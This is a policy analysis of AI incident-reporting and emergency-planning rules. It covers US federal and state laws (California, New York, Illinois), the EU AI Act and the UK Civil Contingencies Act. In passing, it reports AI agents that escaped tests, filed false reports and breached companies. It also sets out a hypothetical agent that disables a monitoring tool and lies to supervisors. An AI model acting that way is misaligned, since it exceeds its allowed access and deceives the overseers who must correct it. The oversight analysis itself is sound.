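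No federal statute seems to support that general requirement. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* noted that the statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration on 17 October. Nearly a month later, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* found that national reporting standards were still in progress. This suggests that companies were not already breaching a reporting duty in October.

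Some narrower laws apply. A developer may have to report a cyber incident to CISA, and state statutes such as California's add other requirements. Members of Congress have proposed more. In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* described one bill that would let officials order a dangerous model shut down and another that would require audits by accredited outsiders. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

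Even without a reporting statute, companies cannot ignore the White House. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays an account of one Friday in June from a source familiar with the matter. Officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and told it to withdraw two newly released models, citing an unexplained national security threat. By 5:30 p.m. the Commerce Department had sent a letter restricting who could use the models and where. The source said the government had approved the release of one of the models beforehand.

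This episode should trouble people who favour light regulation. A company can prepare for a written duty, even a strict one, more easily than for an unexplained demand with a 90-minute deadline. Federal policy in 2026 has combined voluntary standards with sudden orders, which probably gives companies less certainty than a modest statute would.

### How a voluntary standard hardens

A standard without penalties can still acquire legal force, most simply through a contract. A bank that buys AI agents could copy the federal definition of a control incident into its agreement with the developer and require notice of any such incident within two days. If the developer gave no notice, the bank could sue for breach of contract. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on notification, ExecutiveGov reported. Insurers can also apply pressure by asking whether a developer follows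 the practices before they set a premium. The National Law Review predicts that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires.

Courts matter most for victims who have no contract. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what that involves. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this already gives voluntary AI standards legal force in the United States.

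They rely partly on a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver to pick up a storm warning. Most tugs had no receiver, so the owner had followed the custom of the trade, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost very little compared with the lost cargo. A victim of an escaped agent might argue the same way about a missing allowlist, a short list of the only network addresses an agent may reach, which is recommended in the ten practices. A developer would not gain much by showing that its competitors had left their agents connected to the whole internet.

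This partly answers the worry that practice will settle at whatever is cheap, because companies cannot lower the legal standard by all being careless. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow all ten practices and still lose in court if it had skipped some other cheap precaution.

"Legal force" overstates it, however. A court may consider the practices but need not adopt them, and the agencies expressly say that the practices are not legal guidance. A negligence claim also generally requires actual damage, so nobody can sue over a near miss, and hardly anyone would sue over twenty unprocessed visa forms. Ball points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, which leaves few precedents. It could take many years and several serious accidents for judges to work out what a careful AI developer does.

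The hardening of voluntary guidance is also a problem for supporters of the light-touch position, who want companies to be free to experiment. If departing from the guidance means having to justify the decision to a jury, company lawyers may insist on following it to the letter, even where the engineers have a better idea.

### Who writes the standard

A company has good reason to adopt precautions that protect its own systems, but less reason to adopt those that benefit outsiders. Amazon's advice to NIST, as summarised by Technology Policy Institute, presents technical constraints as making agents usable and contrasts them with new bureaucracy. Promptly notifying an outside victim is closer to the bureaucracy. It embarrasses the developer and may lead to a lawsuit, while the victim gets most of the benefit.

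Incidents in 2026 give this worry some support. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government health portal 84 days after it happened, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim's logs may be gone before it learns of a breach. The Philadelphia police called a two-month delay "unacceptable", but Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip in that case and then reported it fairly quickly, so a strict deadline starting at discovery would have made little difference.

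According to a TechRadar article, none of the organisations that these agents hit was training or testing an agent at the time, yet the federal practices are mainly for organisations that do. The article's author runs a company that sells security to potential victims, but the complaint seems fair. The practices cover in detail how a developer should monitor its own machines, but give less attention to the passwords and access tokens that an agent might use on someone else's. NIST took feedback on the practices from its AI consortium's specialist group on agents. Its May workshop included civil society, but attending a workshop gives outsiders less influence than commenting on a draft.

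A separate federal framework for overseeing the most powerful models gave outsiders even less of a say. The White House showed a draft to selected companies, received their edits, and then declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who said the secrecy might give the large companies a head start. A voluntary standard can be public, as the ten practices are.

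Ball would reply that statutes have the same problem. Companies lobby legislatures and regulators too, and a regulator that depends on their expertise finds it hard not to defer to them. Someone who dislikes a private standard can at least write a competing one, but can't set up a rival to a captured regulator. The point about lobbying is reasonable, but a legislature, unlike a private certifier, has to answer to the voters whose hospital or police force an agent might disrupt.

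The other reply is that companies will behave because they fear harsh legislation. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, told a conference on 4 November that the public needed confidence in AI companies, or else 535 legislators would write a regulation that "could kill the industry". The threat may well work. But relying on it means accepting that voluntary standards draw some of their strength from the possibility of compulsion, and the threat will fade if Congress never acts.

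Officials are not relying on trust alone. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves.

 He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the power to check the results and pursue enforcement.

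The companies have promised something similar in an accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in late September, which he called "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), in early December they set themselves a deadline of the end of 2026 for having internal safety teams and outside auditors. They also want the independent committee that will judge whether they have kept the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. The task force's recommendations are due about 1 February, 120 days after its creation, so it will probably have to advise Trump on mandatory reporting before the committee has had time to check anything.

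## The middle course: companies write the plan, the state checks it

The federal government is still deciding whether to make companies report AI incidents, but California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that require it. Those laws also require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but let them decide most of what it contains. The European Union has similar rules and gives its regulator more power over the plans. All of these rules are forms of management-based regulation, which its American supporters call "trust but verify".

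### The argument from evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. He then asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a shortage of information, because AI companies have no settled practice on what to disclose about their models and keep much secret. The report therefore favours making companies publish more and giving outsiders ways to check what they publish, including protection for whistleblowers, evaluations by third parties, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Reports of harm matter because even a perfectly designed safety policy won't prevent every serious failure.

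*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting these ideas into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to plan and disclose is supposed to be worthwhile either way, because it produces evidence for better rules later.

Suppose ten developers publish their plans. Four let the night shift stop a runaway agent without asking anyone, and six require a vice-president's approval. After two years of incident reports, officials can see which companies stopped their agents sooner. If the difference is large, the legislature can make the better practice compulsory, based on evidence it didn't have at the start.

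For this to work, the plans must be detailed enough to compare, and companies must report enough incidents for anyone to learn from them. The Carnegie report is not a fully independent assessment of whether California's law achieves this. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California study, and another contributor has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

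### What California requires

California put the idea into law as SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that passed the computing threshold but earned less than that would have to report incidents but not publish a plan.

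A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The subject closest to an incident plan is a single line, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". That line doesn't mention drills, a shutdown procedure or naming a person who can order a shutdown.

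This was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The committee called the approach very light-touch, but the law is stricter than what this report earlier called a light-touch framework, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own plan.

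A company must put its published framework into effect, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. Another of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates national standards and industry best practice, so a developer should at least have to explain its position on the ten federal practices of October 2026.

The company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. This is sensible for an incident plan, because an attacker could use the details to avoid detection. But it also means the public may be unable to judge the passages that matter most in an emergency.

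Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. California lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois allow this only with the regulator's agreement. The summaries could be valuable, given how many of the incidents of 2026 happened in training or testing. According to the committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but amendments meant to satisfy opponents made them confidential.

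### When a company must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois have adopted the same four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
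- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

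Outside the deception category, a company has nothing to report until someone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, these laws would not require the company to report the theft to any of the three states unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. By then the thief might have had the model for months, and the developer might never learn that a stolen copy was involved. Gomez and colleagues would make the theft itself trigger a report.

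The deception category covers some near misses, but companies have room to argue about which ones. Suppose an agent doing routine programming switches off a monitoring tool and then tells its supervisors that the tool is still running. The agent has clearly deceived the developer, but that doesn't settle whether the episode demonstrates a *materially increased catastrophic* risk, and the company makes that judgement first. A model that leaves its test environment without deceiving anyone doesn't fit the category. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed would probably not have qualified, because they injured nobody and the model doesn't seem to have been hiding anything from the company.

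All three states also have a 24-hour rule, but read literally, it doesn't fill the gap. A developer must tell the police, a public safety agency or another suitable authority if it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone. If a gang has stolen a model and is about to use it against a hospital, the rule doesn't apply, because nobody has been hurt yet and so there is no critical safety incident. That is an odd result for a rule about imminent danger, though most companies would surely call the police anyway, and a court might read the clause generously.

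The narrow triggers were a concession to the bill's opponents, according to the committee analysis, as was the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. New York made a similar concession. According to Mondaq's summary, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required a company to report unauthorised access to weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed a replacement that uses California's list instead.

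The reports can be very short. According to the text of the California statute on Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, name the victims or describe the repair. It may amend the report when it learns more but doesn't have to, so an official could receive three truthful sentences on the fifteenth day and hear nothing more about the incident.

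California ordinarily requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it has finished investigating. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that calling the police within 24 hours in New York does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

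### New York's new office

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) think the similarities between the two states' laws matter more than the differences. That is true of the definitions, but New York has gone further than California in arranging for someone to read the plans.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, will administer the Act. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must register with DIGIT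 and name three people whom officials can contact, though the Act doesn't require any of them to answer calls at night.

Large developers also pay the cost of running the regime, in shares set by the department. This addresses one of Ball's worries, that legislatures fail to fund state regulators. But DIGIT will still take time to staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before the law begins. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced models independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

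The Act also authorises DIGIT to implement the law through regulations and to consider further reporting requirements, including requiring companies to report what happened after a critical safety incident and to send it their frameworks. The second example implies that DIGIT doesn't automatically receive the full framework and may have to read the redacted copy published on the company's website.

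So far the state has mostly issued guidance on procedure. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies, says developers should file their summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. It also sensibly advises them to run a simulated incident, though the Act doesn't require one, to check whether staff recognise a reportable event and can reach the decision-makers.

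The words "in detail" may be the most important difference between New York and California. The state can penalise a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a framework with one vague sentence on incidents arguably isn't compliant. DIGIT might issue a regulation explaining what counts as enough detail, and could ask for response times, named roles and drill results. That would move New York some way towards prescribing the plan without another statute. But the Act doesn't expressly let the office reject a detailed plan for being bad.

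### Illinois's auditors

Illinois requires independent audits, which California and New York considered and dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the National Law Review summarises its main terms. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later.

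From then on, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted framework, but the developer can require the auditor to read the documents on site and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

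An audit could be quite useful for an incident plan. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an engineer with authority to stop any agent will be on duty at all times. An auditor can ask for the rota and discover that nobody was on duty for three weekends in August. A journalist or state official couldn't learn that from reading the public framework.

The auditor, however, mainly checks whether the company did what it said it would. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". For example, if the framework promised that someone would look at urgent alarms on the next working day, the auditor could confirm that someone did.

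Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. A weakness of the Illinois law is that incident plans have no equivalent of common accounting rules, which stop a company from inventing its own definition of profit. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those govern how auditors do their work rather than the plans they audit.

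Audit requirements may spread. According to Smith Moses (2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in New York in May 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act, but it is still in committee. NYU Stern says New York's law lost its original audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

### Europe's staged deadlines

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American state laws do. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The American states set their thresholds ten times higher, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Under Article 55, a provider must evaluate its model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious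 incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, so the regulator doesn't depend on a public version. The deadline for a first incident report varies with the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
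- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and file a final one within 60 days of resolving it. These reports are much closer to what investigators need than the three American forms. An official who receives only a date and a short description can't learn much about what went wrong, and in the first few days the company may not know either. The company has five times as long to report a death as a power cut, which is a little surprising, though it may need more time to establish that its model contributed to a death.

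The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can judge whether a company's plan is adequate as well as whether it is complete. It can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a provider to strengthen its safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

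These powers raise the question of expertise again, because an official who orders stronger safeguards has to know which ones would be stronger. The Act regulates models placed on the European market, so it is less clear whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The American statutes cover a frontier model from the start of its training, and their reporting forms specifically include internal use.

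| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; plan required above $500 million revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Plan required | Published framework on ten subjects | Same subjects, "in detail" | Same subjects, with a yearly audit | Risk assessment and mitigation; the Code adds a framework sent to the AI Office |
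| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cyber breaches, including theft of weights |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient of the main report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
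| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

### Several reports for one incident

A developer that has a serious incident in 2027 may have to report it to three states and the European Commission on three timetables. The three states use the same definitions, so this is a nuisance but far from the chaos of fifty conflicting laws that the Trump administration has warned about. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, which would give the United States something like a national rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

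Each of these states also lets a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, the federal rules must include comparable audits too. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill proposed in Congress in June 2026, could serve as that federal law if it became law and met these conditions.

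Including guidance documents gives voluntary standards another way to become binding. If a state designated a federal guidance document and a developer chose to follow it in place of the state's own rule, failing to meet the guidance would break state law. California, for example, could then fine the developer even if the federal guidance carried no penalties.

Officials in different states may still struggle to combine what they know, because the reports are exempt from public records laws and each state decides what to share. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Officials would then have a chance of noticing if two developers reported similar deceptions to different agencies.

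### Can a company comply with a weak plan?

A company's framework might cover incidents in a single sentence: "Staff who suspect a critical safety incident will inform a senior manager, who will decide on an appropriate response." This would probably be enough in California. In New York, an official might complain that it isn't detailed, but the company could add an organisation chart and a page about its values without improving the procedure. An Illinois auditor could check that the senior manager exists and that staff know how to reach them, and might criticise the company's controls, but would have little basis for finding a breach. Only the European Commission could clearly demand a better plan.

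The laws even give companies a reason to be vague. Suppose a conscientious developer promises to stop every affected agent within 15 minutes of an alarm, but takes 20 in an incident. It has failed to comply with its own framework, and an American state can penalise it. A developer that promised only an "appropriate response" might take two days without breaking its promise. Company lawyers will notice this, and engineers who want precise commitments will have to argue with them.

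A company can also weaken its plan later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The statutes don't require the justification to be good. A law like this would not have stopped Anthropic from abandoning its promise to pause development. It would have required the company to explain the change, which Anthropic did voluntarily.

Defenders of the middle course can reply that a weak plan is at least visible. Before these laws, a developer could avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing, as eight of the companies that made promises in Seoul did. Now a large developer must post even a thin plan on its website, where customers, insurers and reporters can compare it with its rivals' longer ones. It also can't legally overstate what it does, since all three states forbid materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

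This should work fairly well for a bank choosing between two suppliers of AI agents, but it works less well for the people an incident is most likely to surprise. An escaped agent might enter the servers of a hospital that has no contract with the developer. That hospital can't protect itself by reading the developer's framework and buying elsewhere.

The other reply is that nobody yet knows what a good plan contains, so a state that graded plans today would be guessing. The Carnegie report therefore argues that companies should design their own practices while government bodies verify the claims they make. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Because California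 dropped the audits, the objection seems right. Illinois has made a better attempt at verification, and New York may too if DIGIT finds enough staff.

Uncertainty is also a poor reason to leave out the few precautions that are already clear. A legislature doesn't need two years of evidence to require that every plan name someone who can shut a model down, or that the company test the shutdown procedure. Adding two or three such requirements, as Coglianese and Crum would allow, would make it harder to comply with an empty plan while leaving the rest to the developer.

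The narrow triggers are a more serious problem for the argument from evidence, because they limit how much evidence the state will receive. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Widening the definition later may be harder than writing it broadly at the start would have been. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices tend to persist, and two more states have already copied this one.

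Under the main provision for revising California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department's remit doesn't include the definition of an incident, which needs review more. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of its law from 2028, and Illinois's agency can do so from 2029.

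The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly, anonymised figures on critical safety incidents in January 2027. Developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of misbehaving agents in 2026. If the office still counts hardly any incidents for that year, legislators will know that they should widen the definition of a critical safety incident, but will have learned very little about which incident plans work.

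## How private developers differ from public emergency responders

California's law doesn't require a developer to hold drills or to name the person who decides that an emergency has begun. British law has required police forces, fire services and councils to do both since 2005. Some of the British rules would suit an AI company quite well, but others make sense only for a body that serves the public in a particular place and had no part in causing the emergency. Their drafters weren't thinking about AI, so the comparisons with developers below are the author's own unless attributed to someone else.

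### What the law requires of public responders

Britain's 1948 law on local emergency planning dealt only with attack by a foreign power. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) explain that the new Act covers any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the UK, as well as war and terrorism that threaten serious damage to its security. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's systems and stopped it from treating patients could cause an emergency in this sense.

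The Act divides responders into two categories. Category 1 contains the bodies at the centre of most emergencies, such as ambulance services and councils. Section 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires each of them to:

- assess the risk of an emergency from time to time
- keep plans for responding to one, and for continuing its own work in the meantime
- publish those assessments and plans where this would help to prevent or deal with an emergency
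- keep arrangements for warning and advising the public

Category 1 responders must also co-operate and share information with other responders, and councils must advise local businesses on how to keep operating. Category 2 covers bodies such as utilities and transport operators, which matter greatly in some emergencies and not at all in others. They need only co-operate and share information. Many are private companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Category 2 responders*.

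*The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* require every Category 1 plan to identify who decides whether an emergency has occurred, or to provide a way to identify that person. The plan must also set out how that person should decide, whom they should consult and whom they should tell. It must provide for training and for exercises to check that the plan works.

The Regulations leave most of the rest to the responder. A council in a river valley can plan mainly for floods, and one beside an airport for crashes. The Act lets ministers regulate how much detail a plan contains, but the government prefers local bodies to decide what suits their area. Emergency law is therefore closer to management-based regulation than to command-and-control. A fire service writes most of its own plan, so duties as detailed as a fire service's would leave AI companies to write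 most of theirs.

### Why private firms got lighter duties

In the House of Lords, Baroness Buscombe wanted the government to contribute to the costs that Category 2 companies would face under the bill. Lord Bassam refused on the government's behalf, giving two main reasons why the companies didn't need the money (Hansard, 14 October 2004).

One was that most of these companies already had emergency duties under their licences or sector rules. A water company, for example, had to supply water by other means if its pipes failed, and had to take account of vulnerable customers. Without duplicating this work, the bill would connect it to everyone else's planning, because a fire service can't plan properly for a flood if it doesn't know where the electricity substations are.

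The other reason was cost. Lord Bassam wanted to avoid disproportionate burdens on private firms, and the government's impact assessment had found that the cost to each company in each police area would be quite small. He expected a company to attend a few meetings a year, hand over information about hazards or its continuity plans, and join one or perhaps two exercises.

Douglas Alexander, the minister, had said much the same in the Commons. When an MP worried that official guidance might force companies into expenses such as hiring satellites, he replied that utilities' duties were limited to co-operation and information sharing, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 3* (2004). The concern for business has continued, and the government must review the Regulations every five years, mainly to check their impact on transport and utility companies, according to the *Post Implementation Review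 Civil Contingencies Act* (2017).

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 identifies the electricity companies among its Category 2 responders by the licences they hold under the Electricity Act 1989, and those licences impose heavier obligations than Category 2 status does. A company needs no licence to train an AI model in Britain, so if Parliament gave frontier developers only Category 2 duties, they would have only the lighter part of a utility's obligations.

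The argument from cost is also weaker for developers. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a few meetings and two exercises a year. Writing and testing full emergency plans would cost more, but that expense should be weighed against the likely harm. In 2004 ministers were thinking mainly of companies whose services an emergency might interrupt, whereas a developer's own model might cause the emergency.

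Peers also asked who would pay a company for its help during a real emergency, and Lord Bassam said the government would have to decide case by case. An AI developer could hardly expect compensation for stopping its own runaway agent, but it would have a better claim if ministers asked it to withdraw a useful model because a criminal had found a way to misuse it.

### What the reviews found

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) concluded that the Act broadly worked. It drew on 214 responses to a public consultation, along with workshops and interviews. It acknowledges that most of this evidence is "qualitative and subjective", because consistency and co-operation are hard to measure. The review is therefore a good guide to what responders find frustrating, but it can't show how much harm the Act has prevented.

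Of those who answered the question, 69% saw gaps in the list of responders. One gap was the Coal Authority, which deals with the dangers left by old mines. Responders increasingly called on it when the ground collapsed or gas escaped, but they did so informally and usually after something had gone wrong, which often caused delays. The review recommended adding it and the Met Office, the national weather service, to Category 2. The Cabinet Office's *Categorisation of the Meteorological Office and the Coal Authority* (2023) accompanied that change. A government that relies on informal contacts at each AI company is in much the same position as councils were with the Coal Authority.

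Respondents also complained that some Category 2 bodies took little part, which the rules make easy. Responders meet in local resilience forums, one for each police area outside London and one for the capital. A Category 2 company has to attend or be represented at the chief officers' meeting, held at least every six months, only if all the Category 1 members invite it and attendance is reasonably practicable. It need only consider whether to attend any other meeting.

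Some emergency services and councils wanted stronger duties on these companies, but the Cabinet Office found too little evidence to justify them. It would move a body into Category 1 only if the body was one of the main organisations in most local emergencies, the full duties would be proportionate, and there was substantial evidence that the move would fill a gap in capabilities.

The review also considered voluntary standards that the government developed for the forums between 2017 and 2020. Nearly all the forums used at least some of them, and the standards made self-assessment more consistent. But the Cabinet Office thought their voluntary status inherently limited their impact. It recommended a legal duty to have due regard to them, and another to report publicly on compliance with the Act. This partly supports both sides of the argument over AI standards, since a voluntary standard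 can spread widely and still leave gaps. Unlike public bodies, though, AI companies compete for customers, so I expect them to be less willing to adopt a costly standard.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views that closed on 4 October 2026, raises many of the same problems. It again asks whether the list of responders has gaps and whether it should include more operators of critical infrastructure. It notes that the forums have no legal identity and can't direct their members. Responders have a legal duty to co-operate, but in practice the system relies on voluntary co-operation, and some partners engage much more than others. The government aimed to respond within 12 weeks, by late December.

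Central government has largely exempted itself from the Act's duties, which fall on local bodies and, for maritime and coastal emergencies, on a Secretary of State. In other national emergencies, a lead department takes charge and its minister answers to Parliament, but no statute requires the department to assess risks or keep plans in the way a council must. In the 2021 consultation that informed the 2022 review, 78% of those who answered the question wanted the Act to place duties on central government, as did 93% of the local forums. The Cabinet Office says the present model is effective because it gives each risk to the department with the relevant expertise, but has asked for views on changing it.

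### Emergency powers that nobody has used

Part 2 of the Act allows the government to make temporary emergency regulations without Parliament's prior approval. *The Amber Book* (2025), the government's crisis-management manual, explains that, within certain limits, these can do anything an Act of Parliament could do. They must meet three conditions, known as the triple lock: an emergency has occurred, is under way or is about to occur; the measures are necessary and urgent; and they are proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can then make new ones.

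No government has used these powers. Ministers considered them during the coronavirus pandemic and decided they weren't needed. The public inquiry into the pandemic has since recommended reviewing whether the government could use them early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passes more specific legislation.

The government normally relies on emergency powers written for a particular sector, such as energy or water. The Cabinet Office prefers these because Parliament has already scrutinised them for that use, and because the people who must obey them know about them in advance. This is a good argument for the AI-specific powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants. Without them, ministers may have only general powers, which they have avoided using for more than 20 years.

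The general powers may also be too slow. Under *The Amber Book*, the lead department first has to establish that existing law is not enough. It must then get its minister's agreement and draft the regulations with other departments. Parliamentary lawyers must review the draft, and COBR, the government's crisis committee, must agree the wording. Officials might finish this in a day if they had a draft ready, but an AI agent that has escaped from a test might do its damage within hours.

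Under Part 1, ministers can also order a Category 1 responder to perform one of its existing functions in an emergency, but they can't give it a new one. If there is no time for a formal order, they can issue a written direction, which lasts up to 21 days. This power doesn't apply to Category 2 responders, so adding AI companies to Category 2 would help ministers obtain information but would give them no power to have a model stopped.

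### Where the comparison breaks down

A fire service rarely starts the fires it attends, but an AI developer may have to respond to something its own model has done. This affects the most useful part of the British rules, the requirement to identify who decides that an emergency has begun. A council officer has little reason to delay that decision, but for a manager at an AI company, declaring an emergency may mean admitting a mistake, worrying investors and inviting lawsuits. A rule for developers should probably leave less to the manager's judgement. For example, it could require the emergency procedure to start automatically when an agent leaves its test environment or somebody copies model weights without permission.

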